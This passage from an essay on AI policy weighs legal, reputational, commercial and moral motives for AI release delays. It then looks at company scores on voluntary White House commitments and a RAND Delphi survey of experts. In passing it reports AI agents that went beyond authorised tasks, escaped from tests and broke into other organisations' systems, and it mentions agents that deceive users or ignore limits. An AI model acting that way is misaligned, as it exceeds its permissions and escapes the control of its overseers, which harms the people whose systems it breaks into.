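- *Law*: Florida was already suing the company, and European officials were asking about the Hugging Face break-in. If the alignment standard was in the framework that OpenAI published under California's SB 53, releasing the model could also have been illegal.
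- *Reputation*: after July, another agent that went beyond its authorised task would have been extremely embarrassing.
- *Commercial interest*: businesses don't want to buy an agent that deceives them or ignores limits.
- *Conviction*: the people who ran the tests may simply have thought it wrong to release the model.

All four point in the same direction, so the decision can't show how much each mattered. They may also depend on one another. A safety team that believes in its work may find it easier to persuade executives when the company's lawyers agree.

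Anthropic's delay is even harder to attribute to the law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay.

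Public Citizen and the other nonprofits had sued Anthropic less than three weeks earlier, and the company had signed the White House Accord in September. But Amodei had warned about the dangers of AI for years, and a cautious reputation may help Anthropic sell to businesses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The stated purpose of the delay was to make the next model safer, which that estimate doesn't measure.

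Counting only announced delays would make the industry look better than it is, because a company that delays a model makes news, while one that releases a model despite worrying tests may tell nobody.

### Do developers keep their commitments?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about the commitments they made to President Biden's administration. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%.

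A low score may mean that a company did little or that it didn't disclose what it did, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company might have done the same work anyway. But the scores suggest that a voluntary promise is not enough to make companies even prove what they have done.

There is less evidence about binding rules, since SB 53 took effect and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only this year. No study yet appears to have measured whether SB 53, the AI Act or the EU's code of practice increased developers' safety work. Checking whether companies had published their frameworks would not be enough, since several leading developers were publishing similar documents before California required them.

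Researchers could study whether SB 53 changed what companies build by comparing developers just above its revenue threshold with those just below it, before and after the law took effect. But there are so few frontier developers that one unusual company could determine the result.

### What experts expected

When data are scarce, researchers sometimes ask experts. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research institute RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 experts in the United States about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts give their judgments over several rounds and can reconsider them after seeing the group's answers. The three rounds took place in January and February 2025.

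The experts weren't optimistic about most of the measures, and by the end they had become more doubtful that most were feasible. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising.

The support for incentives to find and disclose risks is consistent with Ramakrishnan's argument that ordinary liability gives companies reasons not to investigate. Romanosky and colleagues also suggest protecting researchers from legal claims, which could help outsiders find dangers that a developer has missed. The support for voluntary standards is harder to reconcile with companies' average score of 53% on the Biden-era commitments.

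The experts judged each measure's feasibility as well as its desirability. An expert might think mandatory audits would make AI much safer but that Congress would never require them, so a low rating doesn't mean that audits don't work. The panel thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for the next five to ten years, which probably lowered the rating of every measure that would need a federal law.

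The panel had only 24 experts, so each one makes up about 4% of it. Even if RAND had picked them at random from all American experts, an even split on a question would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A panel with a few more engineers or former regulators might have produced a different ranking.

The early date is at least as serious a limit. The experts answered before California passed SB 53, before the EU published its code of practice, and well over a year before AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Since then, the federal government has used export controls against Anthropic's models, and members of both parties have proposed independent audits. Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive law, so the panel's main forecast has been right so far. But the panel's low opinion of mandatory audits may partly reflect a political situation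 that has since changed.
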